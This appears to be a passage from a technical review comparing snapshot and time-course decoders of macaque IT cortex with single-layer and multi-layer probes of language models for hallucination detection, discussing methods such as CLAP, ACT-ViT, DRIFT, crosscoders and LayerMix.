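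Decoders fitted to 100-millisecond windows matched people about equally well whether the window was centred at 100 milliseconds or almost 100 milliseconds later. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) later combined a similar readout with a model of how experience changes IT neurons to predict how visual experience alters people's recognition (*Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*).

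These decoders used responses averaged over 50 viewings, which are much less noisy than what a brain gets from one glance. Majaj and colleagues estimated that a decoder would need around 60,000 neurons to match human accuracy from a single viewing. That is more than they could record, but a small fraction of the roughly ten million neurons that send signals out of IT. A brain that can pool signals from so many neurons has less need to collect evidence over time.

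### The dispute over single neurons

Earlier researchers debated the same issue by studying one neuron at a time. Optican and Richmond (1987) showed monkeys black-and-white Walsh patterns, which look like irregular checkerboards, and asked how much a neuron's response revealed about which pattern was on the screen. Tovee, Rolls and colleagues (1993) describe the method and dispute Optican and Richmond's conclusion in *Information Encoding and the Responses of Single Neurons in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*.

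Optican and Richmond smoothed each spike train and sampled it every 6 milliseconds over 384 milliseconds, which gave 64 numbers per trial. They used principal component analysis to find a few standard time courses that, added together in different amounts, reproduce most of the variation between trials. The first usually followed the overall firing rate, while the others captured changes in timing. The amounts of the first three time courses in each trial together contained about 107% more information about the pattern than the firing rate alone.

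Tovee and colleagues objected to the way the early analyses estimated information. With only a handful of trials per picture, a response may occur for just one picture by chance, and the calculation treats this coincidence as information. The error grows with the number of values describing each response, so it favours the time course over a simple spike count. Optican and colleagues also noticed the problem and published a correction in 1991.

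Tovee and colleagues studied neurons that respond selectively to faces and applied their own correction. They used four faces, each seen with the monkey's gaze at five positions. The second and third time courses now added only 18.8% and 8.4% to the information. These additions shrank further when the analysis began after the response had started, so they partly reflected differences in how soon a neuron responded to each face. The firing rate over 50 milliseconds carried 84.4% of the information in the rate over 400 milliseconds.

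That last figure, often the one people remember, compares a short count with a longer one. The 50-millisecond rate carried only 52.0% of the information in the first three time courses together. Dividing 52.0% by that last figure suggests that the rate over the full 400 milliseconds carried about 62% of what the time courses did. Even in the sceptics' data, the time course held around 60% more information than the count, though much less than the 107% more reported in 1987.

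Optican and Richmond wanted to know how much information a neuron's whole response contains, whereas Tovee and colleagues wanted to know how much the next area could get in the time available. Responses begin after 30 to 50 milliseconds in V1 and typically after 80 to 100 in IT, with about four stages of processing on the way, so each stage may have as little as 15 to 20 milliseconds before the next one responds. Tovee and colleagues concluded that a stage passes on enough information within 20 to 50 milliseconds and doesn't use a temporal code, at least for rapid recognition. The information in the short windows supports the claim that 20 to 50 milliseconds is enough. The claim about temporal codes depends mostly on the speed argument, since the next area could still use the timing even if it doesn't need it.

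Neither result applies directly to a population, because information carried by the timing of one neuron's response can also appear in a snapshot of many neurons. If one neuron responds sooner to some faces than to others, an observer of that neuron alone has to follow it over time to notice. An observer of 300 neurons could see the same difference in a single time bin, from which neurons have started to fire.

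### Images that IT solves late

None of this settles when to take the snapshot. In 2019 DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT reported a search for images that IT can recognise only with extra processing. The researchers showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to two monkeys, 88 people and AlexNet, an image-recognition network with eight layers and no recurrent connections. The monkeys did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" images, with a d′ at least 1.5 higher, and about equally well on 149 "control" images.

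The team then recorded from 424 sites in IT and trained a separate linear decoder for every 10-millisecond bin. For each image, they noted when the decoders first became as accurate as the monkeys and called this the object solution time. Its median was 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the challenge images. IT began responding to both sets at nearly the same time, so a later initial response can't explain the 30-millisecond delay. The delay also remained when the team matched the contrast and other simple visual properties of the two sets.

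Decoders trained between about 100 and 130 milliseconds did not work in later bins, which indicates that the code in IT changes in this period.

AlexNet's activity also predicted the early response better than the late one, explaining 44% of the explainable variation between 90 and 110 milliseconds but less than 20% later. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better, by about 6 percentage points, and so did a shallow network with recurrent connections. The most likely explanation is that recurrent circuits in the ventral stream continue to transform the response, and that extra layers can partly substitute for extra time. Behavioural results also fit this explanation. When a scrambled picture followed the image almost at once, which is thought to interrupt recurrent processing, performance fell more on challenge images than on control images. The difference disappeared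 when the image stayed on the screen for 267 milliseconds.

A snapshot can be enough even if the brain relies on recurrence. Each decoder used activity from only one time bin, yet for about 91% of the challenge images one of these decoders eventually matched the monkeys. The brain may well need to combine earlier and later activity to solve such an image, but the solution is then present in a single pattern of activity, and a weighted sum is enough to decode it.

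The results give weaker support for a snapshot taken at a fixed time. At 115 milliseconds, half of the control images and most of the challenge images were still unsolved. A later bin would cover more images, as long as those that IT solved early were still readable by then. If they weren't, an observer would need several decoders for different moments and a rule for choosing between their outputs. This would still be simpler than a joint decoder, because no single decoder would have to compare activity from two moments.

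### What defenders can say about the 2026 result

In the recordings of Anthes and colleagues, a decoder given the whole time course identified the category on 42.5% of trials, compared with about 25% for one given a snapshot. Someone who accepts the older evidence can accept these numbers and still argue that the recordings made the snapshot look worse than it is.

The main result depends on the local field potential, which blends signals from many cells. If this blending hides differences between neighbouring neurons, a decoder may need the time course to recover information that a recording with finer spatial detail would show at a single moment. Hung and colleagues found that spikes gave better decoding than field potentials from the same number of sites, and Anthes and colleagues suggest that finer spatial detail could make a decoder less dependent on time. But the full time course also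 gave better decoding in their spiking data, so blurring in the field potential can't fully explain the result.

A related argument, which seems harder to answer, is that the other 19 time bins may be making up for neurons that nobody recorded. Even multi-unit activity comes from a few hundred sites at most, and the accuracy of a snapshot depends heavily on how many sites it covers. In the categorisation task of Hung and colleagues, going from 100 to 256 sites raised accuracy from 81% to 94%, and for identifying individual pictures it rose from 49% to 72%. A simple check would be to plot both decoders' accuracy against the number of sites. If the gap between them narrowed steadily as sites were added, a snapshot of all of IT might lose very little.

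The full time course also gave better decoding than a snapshot on each array separately, which weakens the objection that the snapshot does worse because the response reaches different parts of IT at different times. Anthes and colleagues argue that a single array is the more realistic comparison for a group of neurons that receives input from one small part of IT. For a group that receives input from all over IT, different conduction delays could realign the signals, and the objection would keep some of its force.

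Low accuracy may also explain some of the joint decoder's gain. The monkeys' decoders had to sort single viewings of new photographs into 100 categories, with at most nine other photographs of each category to learn from. A snapshot that is right only a quarter of the time leaves a joint decoder a lot of room to improve, and some of the gain could come from suppressing noise. This also weakens the older evidence that a snapshot is enough, because a joint decoder has much less to add at 94% correct with eight groups, or when responses are averaged over 50 viewings. The macaque data allow a fairer test because monkey F saw each photograph about 16 times. Averaging those viewings before decoding would remove much of the noise that varies between them. If the joint decoder still did better, it would be hard to attribute the gap to noisy measurements.

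The defenders' best argument may be that decoding accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Majaj and colleagues found that V4 decoders failed to match human performance partly because they outperformed people on some of the easy tests. Extracting more information than the animal does doesn't make a decoder a better model of how the animal sees. Anthes and colleagues recorded while the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point, so there were no choices or mistakes to compare with the decoders' output. The lack of a task probably didn't distort the neural responses much. Hung and colleagues found that IT sites distinguished objects equally well during passive viewing and during a matching task, and in the MIT recordings the solution times for individual images were strongly correlated between the two conditions.

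Majaj and colleagues compared decoders with behaviour using average scores on 64 tests, each covering many images. At that level, adding time bins made the match neither better nor worse. But a joint decoder and a snapshot decoder could have the same average scores and still fail on different images, so this comparison can't tell them apart. Doing so would require having monkeys identify the objects during the recording and comparing their mistakes with each decoder's, image by image.

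## The case for reading several layers of a language model together

Researchers who train probes on several layers at once argue that no single layer holds all the information a detector could use. In their view, a language model builds up information about a text over many layers, copies it from token to token, and may overwrite it in the later layers as it computes the next word. A probe at layer 20 would then miss any information that was lost before that layer or that forms after it.

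Most of this work is about detecting hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's output. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) expected the most informative layers to vary with the task, so in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* they gave their probe all the layers as input.

That expectation doesn't by itself justify a joint decoder, because a researcher who knows the task can train a probe on each layer and keep the best one. Reading layers together helps more if the best layer changes from one answer to the next, or if a combination of layers reveals something that no single layer does, as appeared to be true of moments in time in the macaque result. So a joint probe that beats a probe on the last layer is only weak evidence for reading layers together, and the evidence is much stronger if it also beats the best single-layer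 probe.

### Where the signal is strongest

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, mapped the layers and tokens at which a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They had three models with seven or eight billion parameters answer questions from five datasets. For each model, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer for the first three and last three tokens of the answer. On questions about films, the probes did best near the middle of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but in the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The best token also varied, coming early in Mistral's answers and late in those of the other two models.

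For Mistral, the best position was the first token at layer 14. Probes at that position in the other two models scored about 0.07 lower in AUROC than probes at each model's own best position. Every probe on the map reads a single layer, so this gap measures the loss from using Mistral's best position in another model and doesn't show that one position is too few.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built ACT-ViT, a detector that takes in the activations from every layer at every token of an answer. It treats them as an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns, and the thousands of numbers at each position in place of a pixel's three colour values. With 50 layers, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per position, one answer produces about 105 million numbers, or 0.2 gigabytes. ACT-ViT first shrinks this by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value for each of the 4,096 numbers within a group of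 neighbouring positions. A linear adapter, fitted separately for each language model, then converts the vectors to a standard size. Finally, a small vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, divides the result into patches and classifies it.

Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, ACT-ViT consistently outperformed probes at single positions. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found that ACT-ViT benefited from training on several language models at once, which an ordinary probe can't do. But ACT-ViT uses more tokens as well as more layers, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Testing a version with every token but only one layer would separate their effects.

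*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) later tested ACT-ViT with different numbers of tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, ACT-ViT's AUROC was 0.854 with 20 tokens and 0.857 with 100. On a second dataset, it rose from 0.828 to 0.841. The answers were short, so 20 tokens already covered most of them. The paper's own detector, LOTUS, outperformed ACT-ViT on new test questions at both token counts.

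### Attention across the layers of one token

Suresh and colleagues' method, cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), is a cleaner test of reading across layers because it keeps the token fixed. CLAP takes the states of all the layers at the answer's last token. A learned projection compresses each layer's vector, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 128, and the compressed vectors form a sequence with one item per layer. CLAP then adds an extra learned vector at the front of the sequence to collect the result.

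A small transformer of one or two layers then processes the sequence with self-attention. In a language model this operation moves content between tokens, but here it moves content between layers. The extra vector gives layer l the weight

weightₗ = exp(q · kₗ / √m) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √m)

where q comes from the extra vector, kₗ comes from layer l's compressed state, m is the length of both, and the sum runs over the whole sequence. The transformer blends the layers' content in these proportions, and a linear classifier turns the result into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

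Since kₗ depends on the answer, the weights can change between answers. CLAP could rely on layer 12 for a question about a person and on layer 20 for a question about a date. A linear probe on concatenated layers has to use the same weights for both. However, self-attention ignores the order of its inputs unless something marks their positions, and Suresh and colleagues don't mention such a marker in their description of the method. CLAP may still be able to distinguish early layers from late ones by their content.

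They tested CLAP on five fairly small models with two sets of trivia and search questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and a set of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, StrategyQA. The main baseline was a linear probe on the last layer. With both probes trained and tested on the answers the models give when they always pick the likeliest next token, the average AUROC was as follows:

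| Model | Linear probe, last layer | CLAP, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.661 | 0.681 |

The gains range from 0.001 to 0.025 and vary across datasets. For Alpaca, CLAP raised the score on StrategyQA from 0.801 to 0.842 but did slightly worse than the last-layer probe on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.1, every activation probe performed close to chance on StrategyQA, which lowers the average. On TriviaQA alone, CLAP raised that model's score from 0.833 to 0.863.

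Suresh and colleagues also had the models answer each question eight or ten more times with some randomness, to get both right and wrong answers to the same question. When the probes were also trained on these answers, CLAP outperformed the last-layer probe on them by 0.002 to 0.031. The researchers then used CLAP to decide when a model should discard its answer and generate another by a different method. This raised the average share of correct answers from 42% to 54%, compared with 49% when the models always used the alternative method.

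Two of the simpler baselines weaken the case for joint reading. In Gemma 2B, a linear probe on the output of one attention head scored 0.735, more than CLAP did with every layer. A single head captures less of the model's activity than a layer does, but Suresh and colleagues chose the best head using validation data, whereas they did not choose the best layer for the last-layer probe. In Llama 3.1, a measure of uncertainty based only on the model's output probabilities scored 0.697 and also beat CLAP. Because the main baseline reads only the last layer, much of CLAP's gain could come from access to a better layer somewhere in the middle.

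### A weighted sum of all the layers

Suresh and colleagues ran the test that was missing from the macaque study, a linear decoder on all the snapshots joined end to end. In one variant of their probe, they compressed each layer's vector, joined the results and trained a linear classifier, with no attention between layers. In another, they took the largest value of each number across all the layers, which leaves a single vector. These are the scores on Llama 7B, including the widest version of concatenation:

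| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer | 0.820 | 0.859 |
| Largest value across layers | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| Concatenation, linear | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| CLAP with two attention layers | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Plain concatenation did best on both datasets. It beat the last layer by about 0.01, so the other layers contain some useful information, but attention extracted nothing beyond what a weighted sum could. This is consistent with different layers containing separate pieces of evidence that the probe adds up. Taking the largest value did poorly, which suggests that how a detector merges layers matters a good deal. That result also raises a question about the pooling step in ACT-ViT, although ACT-ViT merges only small groups of neighbours.

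The last layer is still the only single layer in that comparison. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, compared concatenation with every layer in turn. They asked whether a model's activity reveals how much more it is going to write. If an answer has T tokens, the probe's target after token t is

rₜ = T − t

and the probe predicts it as a weighted sum of the states at all the layers. On maths problems for schoolchildren, its predictions for Llama-3.1-8B were off by an average of 37 tokens, compared with 70 for a constant guess at the median.

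Merzouk and colleagues compared the layers of Qwen3-4B on the same problems. Single-layer probes had a high error in the early layers, but the error fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The probe on all layers had a lower error than even the best single layer chosen from the test results, which is a better baseline than CLAP's. But they made this comparison on only one model and one dataset, and they show the size of the gap only in a graph.

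Training might explain some of that gap. Merzouk and colleagues fitted their probes by gradient descent for at most 4,000 steps. If the single-layer probes followed the same schedule, the joint probe had an advantage, because it has dozens of times more weights and can therefore change its prediction more in each step. Solving the regression exactly for each layer, with a penalty suited to the number of weights, would show whether the gap remains.

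The joint probe's weights also divide into one slice per layer. To see whether these slices could influence the model, Merzouk and colleagues added single slices to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B while it was writing. At layer 24, this made its answers 0.65 to 1.21 times their usual length, depending on the direction and strength of the change. At layers 8 and 16, most changes produced unnatural text or answers that ran to the length limit. They did not try random directions for comparison, so the effect at layer 24 may not be specific to the probe's direction. Adding one slice at a time also doesn't test whether the model combines layers as the probe does.

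### Changes from one layer to another

A joint decoder can also look at how a token's state moves, which is closer to the claim that the dynamics in macaque cortex carry information. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested this with a probe called DRIFT, which receives comparisons between layers in place of the states themselves. They took four layers of Llama-3.3-70B, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of its depth, and averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens of an answer. For every pair of layers a and b, DRIFT receives

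[h_b − h_a, cos(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b − h_a‖]

which is the difference between the two states, the cosine of the angle between them and the distance between them. The difference is the sum of the updates between a and b. The six pairs give 49,164 numbers for a linear classifier to weigh, though three of the differences are enough to work out the other three.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared DRIFT with probes on six single layers, ranging from 20% to 85% of the model's depth. On HaluBench, a collection of 500 answers to questions from several fields, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.898 and DRIFT had 0.915. On TruthfulQA the scores were 0.718 and 0.729. They report that both improvements held across ten random seeds. The 95% interval for DRIFT's score on HaluBench, 0.889 to 0.938, includes the best single layer's score. The model has 80 layers, and one of the 74 they left out of the comparison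 might have done better.

SAPLMA, a method from 2023, was a better single-layer probe than those in the depth comparison. It reads only the last token of the answer at one layer. It scored 0.911 on HaluBench, roughly matching DRIFT, and 0.751 on TruthfulQA, where it did better than DRIFT. The single-layer probes in the depth comparison averaged over all the tokens, which seems to have lowered their TruthfulQA scores by more than adding the other three layers could raise them. *PARALLAX* describes SAPLMA as reading the last layer in one place and a layer chosen by cross-validation in another.

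To find out whether the differences helped, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also joined the states of three of the layers end to end, without any differences. They ran this version, DRIFT and SAPLMA on 12 models and obtained these averages:

| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, differences between four layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| Concatenation of three layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |

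On TruthfulQA, concatenation beat DRIFT for all 12 models. The states themselves were therefore more informative than the size and direction of the change between them. A linear probe on concatenated states can still compute any difference between them by assigning the two layers opposite weights, so using the full states has little downside.

Concatenation's small lead over SAPLMA on TruthfulQA comes entirely from two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. SAPLMA was slightly ahead on average across the other ten. The largest gain, from 0.706 to 0.817, was for Qwen3-32B, the only model whose activations Hussain and Kantarcioglu had to extract again at a different numerical precision after the first attempt failed. That gain needs to be replicated before it can support any claim about reading across layers.

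They also found that many popular tests of hallucination detection are flawed. In four of their six collections, the prompt contained the answer, and on one of these a method that only compared text, with no access to the model, reached 0.98. Adding layers did not help on RAGTruth, a collection of freely written answers based on source documents, where DRIFT scored 0.471 and the single-layer SAPLMA scored 0.465, both slightly worse than guessing.

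### Unfamiliar tasks

Joint probes might be useful when the test differs from the training data, because the best layer for the old task may not suit the new one. Suresh and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, using 20 pairings of five datasets. They compared CLAP, a joint probe, with several ways of using single-layer probes. CLAP's AUROC was about 4% higher than the last layer's, on average across the five models. It was between 1% and 2% higher on average than that of the layer that had scored best on the training task, ranging from a gain of 3.6% for Gemma 2B to a loss of 1.6% for Llama 3.1. So choosing the layer by its score on the training task removed about two-thirds of CLAP's average advantage over the last layer.

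Another baseline used, for each answer, the layer whose probe was most confident. CLAP's average advantage over this baseline was below 1%, and it did worse on two of the five models. Each probe in the baseline read only one layer. If the best layer varies from answer to answer, a rule for choosing among single-layer probes may provide most of the benefit of reading layers together.

The detectors may also be too weak on unfamiliar questions for such differences to matter. Suresh and colleagues give the actual scores for two of the pairings, in which Llama 7B probes trained on general questions judged answers about which country a city is in. CLAP scored 0.574 and 0.558, and the widest concatenation scored 0.575 and 0.539. All four scores are close to chance, and CLAP's varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between training runs.

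A researcher working alone has reported much larger gains in preliminary results with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer plain English questions about another model's activity, such as whether the text it was processing was in English. A standard oracle receives activations from one layer at a time, while the researcher's version receives them from three or six layers at once, as separate items in its prompt, grouped by layer.

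The single-layer oracle built on Qwen3-4B was right about 65% of the time on seven kinds of question absent from training. Oracles that read three layers reached about 72%, and the best one with six layers reached 76.4%, 11 points above the single-layer oracle. Extra layers made little difference on the kinds of question used in training. Both types of oracle were sensitive to wording, and removing the full stop from a text could reverse their answers.

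The biggest improvements were on simple properties of the text, such as its language or whether a sentence referred to one person. The researcher points out that a model may compute these in its early layers, while the single-layer oracle read a middle layer. The multi-layer oracle might therefore have done better by using one early layer rather than combining several. The researcher did not test this, but training a single-layer oracle on early layers would be a simple check.

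### Evidence from image networks

Vision transformers give a larger set of results. They divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, usually with one more token that summarises the whole image. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, trained probes on nine such networks with 20 image datasets, from photographs of pets to satellite pictures. They took the summary token and the average of the patch tokens from each layer. An attention mechanism much like CLAP's learned how much weight to give each layer.

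Their baseline was a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. Reading all layers with attention raised accuracy by 5.54 percentage points on average. They also tried several combinations in between, and averaging their results over the 20 datasets gives the following gains:

| Layers | Tokens from each layer | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Summary and patch average | Linear | 1.3 |
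| Last | Summary and patch average | Attention | 1.8 |
| Last | All tokens | Attention | 5.3 |
| All | Summary and patch average | Linear | 3.8 |
| All | Summary and patch average | Attention | 5.5 |

Probing all layers instead of only the last added 3.7 points with the same tokens and the same kind of probe, a clearer benefit than any of the hallucination studies found. But a probe on the last layer alone did almost as well when it was given every patch. Much of the information the standard probe missed was therefore in the last layer, but outside its summary token.

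The two ways of adding information helped by different amounts on different images. For reading house numbers, using all the patches of the last layer gave a gain of 30 points, and using all the layers gave 27. For grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, the patches gave 2 points and the layers 7. Using all the layers was more consistent across datasets. The retina result suggests that the last layer had lost detail that earlier layers still held. One well-chosen earlier layer might have supplied that detail, but the main comparison doesn't include one. In a separate analysis, Ciernik and colleagues found that an intermediate layer alone could match the last layer on some datasets.

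Attention clearly beat concatenation here, unlike in the test on Llama 7B. Concatenation fell below the baseline on four datasets, all of which require fine distinctions, such as between models of car or aircraft. The number of categories may explain this, because each category needs its own set of weights. Concatenating all the layers therefore makes overfitting more likely here than in a hallucination probe, which needs only one set. A joint linear decoder for the 100 categories in the macaque experiment would have the same problem.

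### Features that span layers

Probes can show that an extra layer helps, but not how a model spreads a property over its layers. Another method is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express an activity vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as a mention of a particular city. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from one layer, so it can't show whether a feature at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 20.

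A multi-layer sparse autoencoder learns a single dictionary from the vectors of all layers, one vector at a time. Researchers can then see at which layers each feature is active. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, takes in a token's states at all layers together. It calculates one list of feature strengths f and uses it to reconstruct every layer:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗhₗ + b)

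ĥₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The tables E and D contain learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ĥₗ is the reconstruction of layer l. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A feature with large weights in Dₗ for many layers spans those layers.

The Anthropic researchers found that most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Some faded abruptly, but many kept noticeable strength across most of the network. By contrast, the first work on multi-layer sparse autoencoders found that a feature was often active at only one layer for any given token, but that layer varied from token to token.

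A snapshot probe can detect a feature that persists through many layers by reading any one of them. The second pattern is harder to detect, because the feature may appear at layer 8 for one token and at layer 14 for another. A probe fixed at layer 8 would miss it on the second token, so a detector would need to read several layers or pick the right one for each token. Neither pattern requires a decoder to compare layers.

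A crosscoder could detect information that exists only in a combination of layers, because its encoder adds up contributions from all of them before computing whether a feature is present. But the weights in Dₗ show only where a feature appears, not which layers the encoder needed to detect it. Running the encoder on one layer's input at a time would be more informative. Features that no single layer could trigger would be the best candidates for information that a single-layer probe must miss.

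### A closer match to the macaque decoder

The direct counterpart of the macaque study's recurrent network would receive a token's state at layer 1, then at layer 2, and so on to the top. CLAP, ACT-ViT and the concatenation probes combine layers in other ways. NVIDIA's *UniProbe*, which detects hallucinations in models that describe images, uses the same kind of gated recurrent unit as Anthes and colleagues, but runs it along the words of the response rather than through the layers. Merzouk and colleagues mention an earlier predictor of output length that linked the layers with a graph network, which passes information between connected items and needs no running memory.

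A recurrent probe over layers would be easy to build. The shuffling control could be applied to it too, but with the same weakness, since a drop in the score might mean only that the probe had lost information about which layer each input came from. A linear probe on the concatenated layers is a more useful comparison because it has separate weights for each layer, so it always has that information. On Llama 7B, an attention probe did not outperform this linear probe on familiar questions, so a recurrent probe would have to use some pattern across layers that the attention probe did not.

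## The case that one well-chosen layer is enough

Hallucination probes that read every layer have mostly been compared with a weak baseline, a linear probe on the last layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares them with a stronger one, a linear probe on the best layer for each model and dataset, fitted with a strong penalty on large weights. This probe had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.928 for CLAP, an attention probe that reads all the layers.

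The researchers tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three datasets: TruthfulQA and two collections of conversations. Each dataset supplies both true and false answers, so the models only read answers and didn't generate them. The probes had to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's state at the last token. Most of the scores below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Guessing from the length of an answer scored at most 0.610, so the probes were not simply detecting long answers.

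### A difference between two averages

At any layer, the states for true answers have an average, μ₀, and the states for false answers have another, μ₁. The direction from one to the other is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

and projecting a state onto δ gives a single number that tends to be higher for false answers. That number alone had an AUROC of 0.834, although δ accounts for less than 3% of the variation among the states. A linear probe on all of the roughly 4,000 numbers, with no penalty on its weights, reached 0.928. Lee and colleagues then removed the part of each state that lies along δ, trained the same probe on the rest and got 0.499. They conclude that one shift in the average dominates the signal.

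The fall to 0.499 is not decisive, because the same thing would happen with any two-valued property that a linear probe can read, even one whose signal is spread over 50 directions. After the removal, the two classes have the same average in every direction. A logistic regression that starts with a constant guess can reduce its loss only by moving its weights along the difference between the class averages, which is now zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights can do better than the constant guess.

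The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative. Directions in which true and false answers have the same average can still help a probe, because they share noise with δ. Suppose that unusual names in an answer raise the state both along δ and along some second direction. The probe can subtract the second from the first and keep a cleaner signal. If the states in each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and the two clouds have the same shape, the best weights are

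w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is a table of how each pair of numbers varies together within a class. With 4,096 numbers, Σ has more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand answers. A cautious estimate of Σ raised the score from 0.834 to 0.920, and the penalised logistic regression, which never calculates Σ, reached 0.952.

In the macaque recordings, an early time bin might help a decoder mainly by letting it subtract noise from later bins. A single layer of a language model already has thousands of activations that a probe can use to subtract noise, which may be one reason a second layer adds so little.

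Lee and colleagues also trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units on the same layers. Its score was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine conditions. Because the network could have learned a curved boundary between the classes, the similar scores are better evidence for a simple signal than the removal test is.

A short experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested whether δ affects the model's behaviour. Pushing the state at layer 18 one way along δ raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, and pushing it the other way lowered it, with 5.8 percentage points between the extremes. Ten random directions showed no such trend. Pushing along the weights of the full linear probe had a weaker and less regular effect, even though the probe detects false answers better than δ does.

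### Averaging the scores of five layers

The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama, between 14 and 16 in Mistral, and 18 in Qwen. Its neighbours did nearly as well. Lee and colleagues used this band of good layers in a method called LayerMix, which avoids having to pick a layer with the test data. LayerMix scores a linear probe at every layer by cross-validation on the training data and keeps the five best layers. It then trains a separate probe on each and averages their outputs:

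p = ⅕ Σₗ fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the state at layer l, fₗ is the probe for that layer, and the sum runs over the five chosen layers. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, these were layers 17 to 21. The main results were as follows:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP, all layers | 0.928 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average score of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| LayerMix, average score of five layers | 0.954 |

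Moving from the last layer to the best one added 0.034, while replacing the best layer with an average of five added only 0.002. The gain from averaging was statistically significant in six of the nine conditions, but Lee and colleagues present averaging mainly as a way to match the best layer without knowing in advance which one it is. When they repeated the comparison on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix equalled or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 conditions, and its largest gain was 0.008.

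Averaging more layers didn't help overall. Averaging ten layers scored 0.952 and averaging all of them scored 0.944, presumably because the weaker probes diluted the stronger ones. But on FaithDial, one of the conversation datasets, averaging all layers scored 0.958, just above LayerMix at 0.957 and the best layer at 0.954, so even mediocre layers may contribute some separate evidence.

CLAP beat the last layer by 0.010, in line with the small gains that Suresh and colleagues reported. But a probe on the middle layer, which requires no search, beat CLAP by 0.013. This supports the suspicion that CLAP gained from access to a better layer and not from combining layers. CLAP also seems able to use each layer's position as well as its content, since the published code, as Lee and colleagues describe it, marks that position.

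The comparison put CLAP at a slight disadvantage. Lee and colleagues trained it with three-fold cross-validation and the other probes with five-fold, so CLAP was trained on two-thirds of the data each time and the others on four-fifths. They also tuned the penalty for their linear probes but describe no comparable tuning for CLAP. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised the best layer's score from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain almost as large as the difference between CLAP and the best layer in the main results.

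### What averaged scores leave out

LayerMix is a good test of whether several layers hold separate evidence. If five probes make partly independent errors, averaging their scores cancels some of those errors and raises the AUROC. The AUROC rose by only 0.002, so neighbouring layers seem to hold nearly the same evidence about these answers.

This is not evidence about information in the relation between layers, because each probe in LayerMix learns its weights without seeing any other layer. If a property showed up only in how the state at one layer compared with the state at another, every probe would perform at chance, and so would their average. LayerMix would also be unlikely to choose the right layers, because it ranks them by how well each does alone. A layer that contained no signal but shared noise with a better layer could be useful to a joint decoder, yet it would rank near the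 bottom.

Concatenation avoids both problems. An average of five linear scores, before conversion to probabilities, is a weighted sum of the five concatenated states. But concatenation fits all the weights together, so it can give one layer a weight that helps only in combination with another layer's. With enough data and a suitable penalty, it should do at least as well as averaging.

### Probes that follow the state through the layers

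Lee and colleagues did try some probes that can compare layers. They built twelve alternatives to the single-layer probe, seven of which take features from several layers:

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the length of the state across layers | 0.773 |
| Length ratios and angles between successive layers | 0.798 |
| Differences between successive layers | 0.810 |
| Lengths and angles compared at gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers | 0.840 |
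| One projection from each of 15 layers | 0.862 |
| States of three layers joined end to end | 0.870 |
| Layers treated as steps in time | 0.890 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |

The other five methods don't test reading across layers. One was meant to detect differences in how the states vary within each class, two translated states into the model's vocabulary, and two were meant to make the features of different datasets compatible. Four scored between 0.680 and 0.885, and the fifth applies only when a probe is moved to a new dataset.

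None of the seven scored close to a single layer, which seems to count heavily against joint reading. Several of them, though, discarded most of the state before looking for a pattern. The fitted curve, for example, reduces the whole passage through the network to 12 numbers describing how the vector's length changes. These numbers scored as high as 0.773, which is perhaps surprising because they contain nothing about the vector's direction.

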